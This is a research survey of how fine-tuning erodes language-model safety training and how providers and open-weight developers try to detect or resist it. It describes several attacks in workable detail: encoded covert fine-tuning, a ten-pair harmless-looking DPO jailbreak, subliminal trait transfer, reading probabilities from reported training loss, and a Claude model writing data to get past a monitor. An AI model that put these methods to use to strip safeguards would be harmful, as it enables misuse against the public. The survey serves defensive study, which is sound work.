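One proposal is that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without safety training tends to continue such an opening as a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its responses to begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

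To find where safety training had changed the model, they compared the safety-trained version with the base version at each position in a response. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token v, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when P gives a high probability to tokens that are unlikely under Q. Here P comes from the safety-trained model and Q from the base model. Suppose that at the first position P gives the token "I" a probability of 0.95 and Q gives it 0.10. Treating all other tokens as one, the divergence is

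0.95 log(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.90) ≈ 1.99

If the probabilities of the likeliest token at a later position are 0.60 and 0.55, the divergence there is only about 0.005.

Qi and colleagues calculated this divergence along harmful answers to 330 requests and averaged it at each token position. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer has begun, the two models continue it in much the same way. Standard safety training does little to prevent this, because people who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalise.

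This helps explain why harmful examples work so quickly. They begin with tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns very low probability, and these produce the strongest corrections. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's output distribution changed most at the first few tokens.

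If the damage is concentrated in the opening of a response, protecting the opening should prevent most of it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified loss that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to those of the original model. After training on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. After training on a harmless dataset of summarised conversations, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model did the task almost as well. The modified loss reduced accuracy on maths problems more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. An attacker who runs the training can avoid this protection by using the ordinary loss.

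They also tried to make the safety training deeper, using 256 examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This cut the success rate of attacks that supply the first tokens of a harmful answer from between 42% and 57% to less than 5%. The resulting model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break it, although the attack success rate was often lower than before, so shallow safety training is at most part of the explanation.

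Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still describe safety training as shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still has the model decide early whether to refuse, but in an explicit assessment before the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports that, on safety data, its KL divergence from the base model stays high well beyond the first tokens. This is evidence of deeper training, but doesn't by itself show that the training would survive further fine-tuning.

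### A feature that many refusals share

Ten harmful examples can undo refusals on hundreds of requests that they don't resemble. This would be surprising if a model learned a separate refusal for each topic, but it makes sense if refusals depend on a shared internal feature. Cao and colleagues credit Arditi and colleagues (2024) with identifying such a feature. Researchers record the model's activations, which form a long list of numbers, shortly before the response begins. They then compute

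r = (mean activations for harmful requests) − (mean activations for harmless requests)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the model tends to refuse requests whose activations lie far along it. Later research found several related directions instead of one.

Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because its wording sounds dangerous. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested whether training models to give such requests ordinary, helpful answers would also weaken their refusals of harmful ones. After the training, the models complied with harmful requests more often.

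The transfer depended on two conditions. The model had to have initially refused many of the training requests, and their wording had to lack any superficial pattern from which it could learn a narrow exception. In a version of the experiment where the requests had such a pattern, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 94% of them, and its ASR on harmful requests after training was 5%. In a version without one, it initially refused 91%, and the ASR was 69%. These figures are rough because Wang and colleagues ran each version once and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

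A shared feature would explain this result and why the obedient persona in the 2023 study was so effective without any harmful content. The finding matters to developers because they often fine-tune models to reduce needless refusals, and in doing so they could meet both conditions by accident.

Ordinary training could disturb the refusal feature in several ways. *RefusalGuard* (2026) suggests that activations for harmful requests may drift away from the region associated with refusal, or that the region may change shape. Training on the new task may also shift activations along directions that refusal depends on.

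### Has the model forgotten what is harmful?

Neural networks can lose abilities that new training data doesn't exercise, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this might explain why fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, but they didn't test the idea. Refusal rates can't show whether it is correct, because they fall both when a model can no longer detect harmful requests and when it still detects them but answers anyway.

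Cao and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with linear probes. They trained the probes on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last of the markers that follow it, just before the response begins. At each point they calculated

d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / (standard deviation of the scores)

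and divided it by the value for the original model.

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned version had between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the response, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the separation, compared with 87% for the others. Versions whose harmful compliance had risen more tended to keep less separation at that point (rank correlation −0.87).

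These models had evidently not lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The result is slightly weaker for requests from sources not used to train the probes. On those requests, versions with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the response. Probes show only that information is present, so Cao and colleagues make no claim about whether the change before the response causes the compliance.

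In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%. In a damaged model, the internal signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. By copying activations between the original and damaged models, they found that the late layers controlled whether the model refused or complied. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. Starting the response with a refusal phrase cut the ASR by 50% without retraining, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased the model's ability to distinguish requests it should refuse.

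The model could still be forgetting in a milder way, recognising harmful requests but no longer tending to refuse them. Even this doesn't explain why fine-tuning on maths problems usually didn't weaken refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments, since maths problems contain no examples of refusals either.

### Where the explanations conflict

The early-token and shared-feature explanations partly describe the same event. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at the token just before the response, where the model computes the first token of its answer. A change there would both weaken the shared feature and alter how the response begins.

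Researchers disagree more about which data cause the damage. Some blame a small number of unusual examples whose updates conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues found that examples chosen for high conflict, for low conflict and at random all did similar damage. They conclude that unusual examples can break safety training but aren't necessary. Cao and colleagues, however, found large differences between datasets, and Wang and colleagues saw only modest damage from the harmless datasets used in earlier research.

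The style of the training answers may explain why some of these results differ. A model trained on general instruction data learns to begin a helpful answer to almost any request, whereas one trained on maths solutions learns a narrower format. This would fit the evidence on early tokens, but it doesn't explain why the maths problems damaged OLMo-2-13B. Cao and colleagues don't establish which data change the model enough to weaken its refusals.

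Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage occurs. Guo and colleagues place it mainly in the final layers. Cao and colleagues found that the versions of their models with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. Both could be right if the change starts in the middle layers and takes effect in the final ones.

### Emergent misalignment

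Fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour that has little to do with refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code and found that it became misaligned on unrelated questions. In a control, they presented the same code as serving an educational purpose, and fine-tuning on it had little effect. The misalignment must therefore depend partly on the apparent intention behind the code.

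*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes several follow-up studies. Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found a misalignment rate of 0.68%, compared with 0.07% for the same models without this training. The rate doubled when prompts asked for answers in a structured data format. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced a similar effect with smaller datasets of bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In a comparison of training topics across six models, these two topics were also among the most harmful.

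Shallow safety training and a shared refusal feature don't explain this well, because the model misbehaves on questions it has no reason to refuse. *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) draws a different explanation from this research, that a model may infer what kind of process produced its training data. Code that is insecure for no stated reason suggests a careless or malicious author, and the model may take on other traits of such an author. An educational purpose removes that implication, which would explain the control's result.

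### Models trained on drunken text

Shetty and colleagues applied this idea to drunkenness. Drunk people tend to be less guarded, so the researchers asked whether a model trained to write like them would be too. *Researchers get AI 'drunk' to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots* (Mackey-Laws, 2026) publicised the study for the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in September 2026, although all the models studied date from 2024 or earlier.

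The researchers fine-tuned models on about 57,000 messages from Reddit and a website that collects texts sent by drunk people. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4 complied with 41% of them after this training. The table gives the results for three open-weight models and for two comparison datasets.

| Model | Drunken texts | Drunken texts without the toxic ones | Ordinary dialogue with added typos |
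|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 81% | 85% |

Toxic language doesn't seem to be responsible, since removing it raised the rate in two models and lowered it slightly in the third. Shetty and colleagues also conclude that surface style alone doesn't explain the effect. But style seems to matter more than they suggest, because typos alone produced a rate about four-fifths as high as drunken text did in both Llama models, and a higher one in Mistral.

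The comparison can't show how much of this comes from the typos. It includes neither the original models nor models trained on the same dialogue without typos, so ordinary conversational data might have done similar damage. The researchers also added an instruction to the test prompts, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the training.

The effect on privacy varied even more between models. In scenarios about other people's secrets, GPT-4 rated revealing the secret as acceptable 6% of the time before training on drunken text and 75% of the time afterwards. Mistral 7B's rate stayed at 10%.

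### What a developer should expect and recheck

A developer who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose should assume that its refusals may have weakened until tests show otherwise. The risk is probably greatest with broad instruction data, and greater when training changes all the weights. In Cao and colleagues' tests on instruction data, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA training and with 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Chance also matters, since harmful compliance rates differed by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26, between runs that differed only in their random seed. A developer therefore needs to test the exact weights that will be deployed, even if an earlier run with the same data passed.

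Those tests should cover many kinds of harm. In the 2023 experiments, harmless training data consistently weakened refusals more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for checking and repairing fine-tuned models, uses several safety benchmarks because a single benchmark is an unreliable summary of a model's safety. Developers should also test models on harmless requests, since Li and colleagues note that fine-tuning can make a model refuse too much as well as too little.

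Chat tests are not enough to assess a model that will work as an agent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a model look aligned in chat evaluations but left it misaligned in agent tasks.

Adding refusals to the training data helps, but it may not restore the original level of safety. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 safety examples it was 22.1%, still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Safety examples helped more against a deliberate attack, where mixing 100 of them with 100 harmful examples reduced the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%.

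A developer with access to the weights can also use Cao and colleagues' probes to compare versions of a model before choosing one. The probe reading taken just before the response requires no generated text, and it ranked versions of the same model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened. Readings can't be compared across different models or converted into a compliance rate, so the developer still needs to fully test the chosen version's answers.

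## Can a company that sells fine-tuning stop harmful jobs?

A customer who fine-tunes a model through a hosted service can weaken its refusals, either by accident or on purpose. The provider has an advantage over a developer that publishes its weights, because it sees the data before training on it, chooses the loss, keeps the finished weights and handles every request to the tuned model. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) say in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that a provider's checks should catch nearly all misuse and rarely get in the way of honest customers.

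### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can start by limiting who may tune its models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which Halawi and colleagues attacked, to self-serve customers in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. Since 2 July, a customer must also have used a tuned model within the past 60 days. On 6 January 2027 OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. Their existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

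Other companies have sold similar services. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's service for fine-tuning its Gemini models and Amazon's for fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, both documented in 2024.

The provider can next check the training data. According to Davies and colleagues, OpenAI rejects a dataset if too many of its examples break the company's usage policies. During training, the provider can mix in examples of refusals, or use a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Afterwards, it can test the tuned model and withhold it if refusals have weakened. Once the customer starts using the model, classifiers can check each request and reply.

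Halawi and colleagues thought that combining these checks would fairly easily stop the attacks known before theirs. For instance, a moderation classifier can reject openly harmful examples.

### When no single example looks harmful

Their own attack was harder to stop. They taught GPT-4 an encoding, and it then followed 99% of harmful instructions written in that encoding, while its replies to plain English stayed harmless. The training data contained no harmful examples in readable text.

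GPT-4 is long outdated, and so is part of this result. Davies and colleagues found that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from late 2024 could decode such examples. Even a weaker monitor flagged many of the exchanges as suspicious, because people rarely send chatbots encoded messages.

Davies and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They showed that a dataset can be harmful as a whole even if every example in it, and every later exchange with the tuned model, is ordinary and harmless when read alone. They call a check that reads one exchange at a time "pointwise". If the attacker's examples have the same distribution as honest ones, then for any pointwise check

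P(flag | attacker's example) = P(flag | honest example)

A better classifier doesn't help, because the harmful pattern lies in the relation between examples. A provider could make the check stricter, but the provider would then reject honest customers as often as malicious ones.

The equation describes an ideal attack, and real attacks only approximate it. The experiments, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, had the models answer multiple-choice questions rather than give detailed instructions. Davies and colleagues outlined an extension to longer answers but did not test it, and they don't consider the attack the most practical one available. A provider could also look for patterns across many examples, though this is difficult with large datasets. Davies and colleagues found that an attacker can make the pattern fainter with little loss of accuracy.

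Screening can also fail simply because harmless material surrounds the harmful part of an example. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that two safety classifiers blocked far fewer harmful examples in this form. The harmful text is still present and readable, so a classifier that judges shorter passages might find it.

Anthropic has tested how well an AI system can search for such gaps. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The monitor resembled those that Anthropic uses in production, but Claude could practise against it, which an outside customer normally can't do, and Anthropic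 has other defences behind the monitor. The result is still a reason not to treat a clean screening report as evidence about the finished model. Developers can also use the data that got through to improve the monitor.

### Ten harmless preferences

Preference training poses a different problem, because a dataset can be innocent in every respect and still do the damage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same request x, without a separate reward model. Its loss is

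loss = −log σ(β[log p(y⁺|x) − log p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x) + log p₀(y⁻|x)])

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant that scales the result. The bracket measures how much the gap in likelihood between the two responses has grown relative to the original model. Training can widen this gap by making the preferred response more likely or the rejected one less likely.

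In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) used ten pairs, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepted. Each pair had a harmless everyday request, with a helpful answer as the preferred response and a refusal as the rejected one. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 300 harmful requests, each sent five times. The rates before training are calculated from the increases reported in the paper.

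| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 59.1% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6% | 70.2% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9.8% | 54.8% | $0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 5.9% | 81.7% | $0.10 |

GPT-5-mini judged the responses. On a sample of 288, it agreed with each of two human raters more often (82% and 81%) than they agreed with each other (76%).

The loss explains much of the effect. At the start p and p₀ are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.2 and a short helpful answer has a log-probability of −10. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so improving the answer can add at most 10 to the bracket, which lowers the loss to 0.13. The refusal's log-probability has no lower limit, and reducing it by 40 would alone lower the loss to 0.0003. Since the helpful answers came from the model itself and were likely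 from the start, suppressing refusals soon reduces the loss more than improving those answers does.

A refusal to answer a gardening question can use the same words as a refusal to answer a question about explosives, and both seem to depend on shared internal features, so making one less likely also makes the other less likely. Yoon and colleagues observed this in Llama 3.1 8B. As training made the refusals in the training pairs less probable, refusals of harmful requests outside the data also became less probable, and the attack success rate rose. When they replaced the refusals in GPT-4o's training pairs with other unwanted responses, the rate reached only 21%.

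Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same harmless answers has a weaker effect because the model already gives them high probability, so there is little to correct. Wang and colleagues' experiments with supervised training needed requests that the model had initially refused. DPO doesn't need such requests, because every pair includes a refusal whether or not the model would have written one.

An honest customer could easily do the same thing. Yoon and colleagues applied the method to harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B had wrongly refused because they sounded dangerous. As intended, false refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4% of 250 safe prompts, but the attack success rate on a separate benchmark of harmful requests rose from 11.3% to 87.3%. The training requests came from the same collection as the 250 safe prompts, so false refusals may fall less on new requests.

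The tuned models mostly kept their abilities. GPT-4.1's score on school maths hardly changed (80.0% before and 80.4% after), but GPT-4o's score for following instructions fell from 91.1% to 82.3%. Using LoRA did not protect Llama 3.1 8B, where the attack success rate was 84.6% with LoRA and 63.3% with full fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found the reverse with supervised instruction data, so neither method is safer in general.

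OpenAI's service did block one earlier method, which also used ten harmless questions but trained the model first to refuse them all and then to answer them. The service accepted this method for GPT-4o but rejected it for all the GPT-4.1 models. Yoon and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had learned to recognise the pattern. A provider can't block the preference pairs in the same way without also turning away customers who want fewer needless refusals. When five recent language models audited the pairs for malicious intent, four never flagged them and the fifth flagged them 8% of the time.

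A provider could run a standard set of harmful requests on every tuned model before release. This would show whether tuning had made the model more likely to answer them, whether the customer was honest or an attacker. Looking for intent may be the wrong approach, because an honest customer's tuned model answers harmful requests as readily as an attacker's, and does so in plain language.

### Traits that pass through numbers

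In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from lists of numbers that a "teacher" model wrote. This is harder to test for because a reviewer who reads the lists sees only numbers. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, found it reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile in open-weight models. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers. They then trained student models on 10,000 of the lists and asked them questions such as which animal was their favourite.

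The original Qwen2.5-7B model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After LoRA training on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 1.0% with a rank-2 adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and never appeared in Llama 3.1.

The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt in training and testing, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty in testing. Nief and colleagues traced this to particular tokens by switching the adapter on at some positions and off at others. Most of the effect returned when they switched it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, so the word had become something like an unintended trigger.

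The dependence on LoRA may not reassure a company that sells fine-tuning, since hosted services often use low-rank training. OpenAI doesn't publish its full procedure, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies to its models. Because of the dependence on context, a provider should test a tuned model with the system prompts that appear in the customer's data. A hidden trait may not show without them. Even then, a test can miss a trait that emerges only with added clean data, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

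To attack a hosted service through subliminal learning, an attacker may need a misaligned teacher built on the same model as the student. An attacker who already has such a model has less reason to make another.

### What the training loss gives away

A fine-tuning service can leak information about the original model even if the customer never uses the tuned one. Customers want to see the loss during training because it shows whether the job is working. But anyone who sees the loss can reverse the logarithm and work out the probability that the model gave to the uploaded response. For a response of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 1.02, and

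e^(−1.02) ≈ 0.36 = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9

While the weights are still close to their original values, the reported training loss also describes the original model. An attacker who can't get token probabilities from the ordinary API might get similar information from the training report and use it to judge how close a failed prompt came to succeeding. The provider can round the reported loss or average it over many examples, but either change also makes the report less useful to honest customers.

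### Auditing the tuned model

A company that tests the finished model doesn't have to guess a dataset's effect from its content, but a standard test can miss behaviour that appears only with a trigger or in code. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini therefore gave both the data and the model to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the training examples, question the original and tuned models, and run a benchmark of harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to an attack it suspected, for example by adding a possible trigger to each request. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

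Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless jobs. The attacks included an obedient persona, backdoored code, two encodings, subliminal learning, and a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. The agent audited each of the 13 jobs 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of attack audits in which the agent flagged the job, depending on how many false alarms the provider would accept.

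| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

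The main result, 56.2% detection with 1% false alarms, is less reliable than it seems because each set of tools had only 100 audits of honest jobs, so 1% is a single audit. At that false alarm rate, adding summaries cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, presumably because a few honest jobs received very high scores. At 5% false alarms, the three fullest sets of tools perform about equally well. The test also used only five honest datasets, which can't represent everything customers upload.

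Some of the false alarms are correct if the provider's aim is to avoid releasing unsafe models. A model tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Another benign job used the Alpaca dataset, which is known to weaken refusals.

Even a 1% false-positive rate would create a lot of review work. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious. The agent would catch five or six of them and also flag about 100 honest ones. Only about one flagged job in 19 would be malicious, so a provider could not automatically ban everyone the agent flagged. An attacker could also submit several jobs from separate accounts. If each malicious job has a 56.2% chance of detection, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 82% (1 − 0.562³ ≈ 0.82). Limits on who can open an account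 would therefore make the audit more effective.

The agent did best on the encoded attacks, where earlier defences had been weakest. It learned both encodings from the training examples, used them to question the tuned model and decoded the harmful replies. Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate. When the agent did flag it, this was often because the data contained a suspicious instruction to reply only with numbers.

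Combining several audits reduced the noise. A single agent using only the data and conversations with the models detected 5.6% of attacks with no false alarms. A second agent, which reviewed ten such audits and could investigate further, detected 49.4%, though at a much higher cost.

Claude Sonnet 4 is now old, and newer models are better at auditing training data. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, all five recent auditors flagged the obedient-persona data every time without access to the tuned model. Those tests covered only attack data, so they don't show how often the same auditors would wrongly flag honest customers' data. The agent's own tests included only supervised fine-tuning. It might catch the preference attack by running its benchmark, but this is untested.

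### Limiting what training can change

A provider can also accept a suspicious dataset and restrict what the model learns from it. Qi and colleagues tested a modified loss that limits how much training changes the first few tokens of a response. A customer of a hosted service can't switch it off. This defense relies on a response being recognizably harmful from the start, but harmful content can also come later. Kazdan and colleagues have trained models to open with a refusal and then comply.

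An and colleagues propose a method that judges every token. It uses two fixed reference models, one with its safety training intact and one that the researchers deliberately broke by training it on toxic data. The broken model gives harmful text a much higher probability than the safe one does, while the two mostly agree on harmless text. If s and b are the probabilities that the safe and broken models give to a token, and the method's own constant β is small, the update for that token is multiplied by roughly

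min(1, 2s/(s + b))

When both models give a token a probability of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 and the model learns from the token as usual. When the safe model gives it 0.001 and the broken one gives it 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.004, so the token has almost no effect on the weights. An and colleagues report that this method preserved refusals whether the harmful examples stood alone or were embedded in harmless ones, and that models still learned the customer's task.

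The method depends on the training data containing harmful tokens. On a dataset of ordinary helpful answers, the two reference models should agree on almost every token, so training would proceed at full strength. The method would therefore probably do little about harmless instruction data that happens to weaken refusals. It applies to supervised fine-tuning, not to DPO.

A provider could also filter examples by their gradients, which are the changes to the weights that the examples call for. Yoon and colleagues compared gradients in Llama 3.1 8B using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The average gradient of their harmless preference pairs had a similarity of 0.158 with the gradient for answering harmful requests and −0.135 with the gradient for refusing them. For a supervised attack on similar harmless questions, the figures were 0.072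 and 0.009. They used these measurements to explain the attack, but a provider has the weights and could use the same calculation as a warning.

The test would not reliably separate harmful jobs from honest ones, because the gradients of an honest customer's preference pairs would point the same way. Removing the worst-looking examples might not reduce the damage much, since Guo and colleagues saw similar damage from harmless examples that conflicted little with safety training.

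### Repair and monitoring

If tests show that refusals have weakened, the provider can retrain the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. This works best when the damage is accidental, as it was in Guo and colleagues' experiments. It is less reliable against a hidden attack, because a model that still refuses plain harmful requests has little to learn from more examples of refusing them. This retraining failed on four of Li and colleagues' five backdoored models.

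The original model can also help while the tuned one is in use. In a defence Kazdan and colleagues tested, the original model writes the start of each reply and the tuned model continues from there. If the original model begins with a refusal, the tuned one may follow it. However, the provider has to run two models, and an attacker can counter this defence by training the tuned model to refuse first and then comply.

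Classifiers that check the model's replies are the last barrier. They are fairly well suited to catching the preference attack, since the model's harmful answers are readable. Yoon and colleagues tested their tuned models through OpenAI's service, so their success rates already reflect any output checks OpenAI applied at the time.

Attackers seem to face a trade-off between hiding the training data and hiding the model's replies. The innocent-looking preference pairs produce openly harmful answers, while teaching a model to encode its replies requires strange training data. Davies and colleagues' attack hides both but extracts very little information per exchange. A provider is therefore better off judging the data, the test results and the customer's later use together than setting a separate threshold for each. If it discovers misuse late, it can still switch off the tuned model, because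 the customer never received the weights.

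## What changes when anyone can download the weights?

A company can switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall copies of published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month.

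### Controls that stop working

Users can leave out any filter the developer supplies, and account bans have no effect on someone who runs the model on their own hardware. The developer also can't monitor for misuse because it can't see how people use the model. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the fix reaches only those who choose to install it (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026), and attackers have good reason to keep the old version.

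Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Only one such group has to do the tampering, though, because it can then share the altered model. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

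Fine-tuning is the best-studied way to tamper with a model, but an attacker can also edit or delete particular weights, attach an adapter, or merge the model's weights with another model's. They can also suppress the internal feature that many refusals depend on, either in the weights or while the model runs. Even quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory, can impair a model's safety. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning alone.

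### TamperBench

Published claims about resistance to tampering are hard to compare because each research group chooses its own attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

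Two of the nine attacks were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, one using LoRA and one updating all the weights. Another two did the same with harmful data, and a fifth used harmful data in several languages. Three were forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains a model on harmful answers to prompts that also contain a jailbreak-like element. The last altered the model's internal activations while it ran, without changing the weights.

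Fine-tuning has many settings, and an attack that fails with one choice may succeed with another. Hossain and colleagues therefore gave each attack 40 trials against each model, using software that chooses new settings in light of earlier results. From these trials they kept the most harmful model that was still capable. If M is the original model and Mₕ is the model after tampering with settings h, the reported score is

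max over h of H(Mₕ), subject to U(Mₕ) ≥ 0.9 × U(M)

H is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, which rises when answers to harmful requests are compliant, specific and convincing. U is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The condition allows U to fall by at most 10% of its original value.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, including the five with added defences. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, scoring 0.82 with all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. Altering activations did less damage to the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, as earlier research on weakened refusals would predict.

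Without the cap on accuracy loss, the search can find models that comply with every request but have little knowledge left. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. With the cap, a tampered version of that model must keep an accuracy of at least about 53% to count. The cap is still a convention. Raising it to 20% produced higher harmfulness scores, and an attacker who needs help with only one subject may not care about accuracy in the others.

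The search matters because a real attacker can try again. Suppose only 1 in 20 choices of settings defeats a defence. A researcher who tests one random choice will probably report that the defence works, but 40 random choices would include a successful one 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87). The highest of 40 scores is likely to be partly luck, so the exact values are probably a little high. But luck can't explain the overall result, since models typically score far lower before tampering.

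Larger models seem no safer. In a smaller test with 30 trials, LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data gave a score of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. Even the two larger models are much smaller than the leading open-weight models of 2026.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Since a developer can't control what happens after release, some researchers try to train the model so that later tampering fails. The general idea is a contest between two players, written as

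min over θ of max over δ of L(θ + δ)

Here θ is the set of weights the developer will release, δ is the change an attacker makes to them, and L is a loss that is high when the altered model complies with harmful requests. The attacker picks the change that does the most damage, and the developer looks for weights that keep even this damage small.

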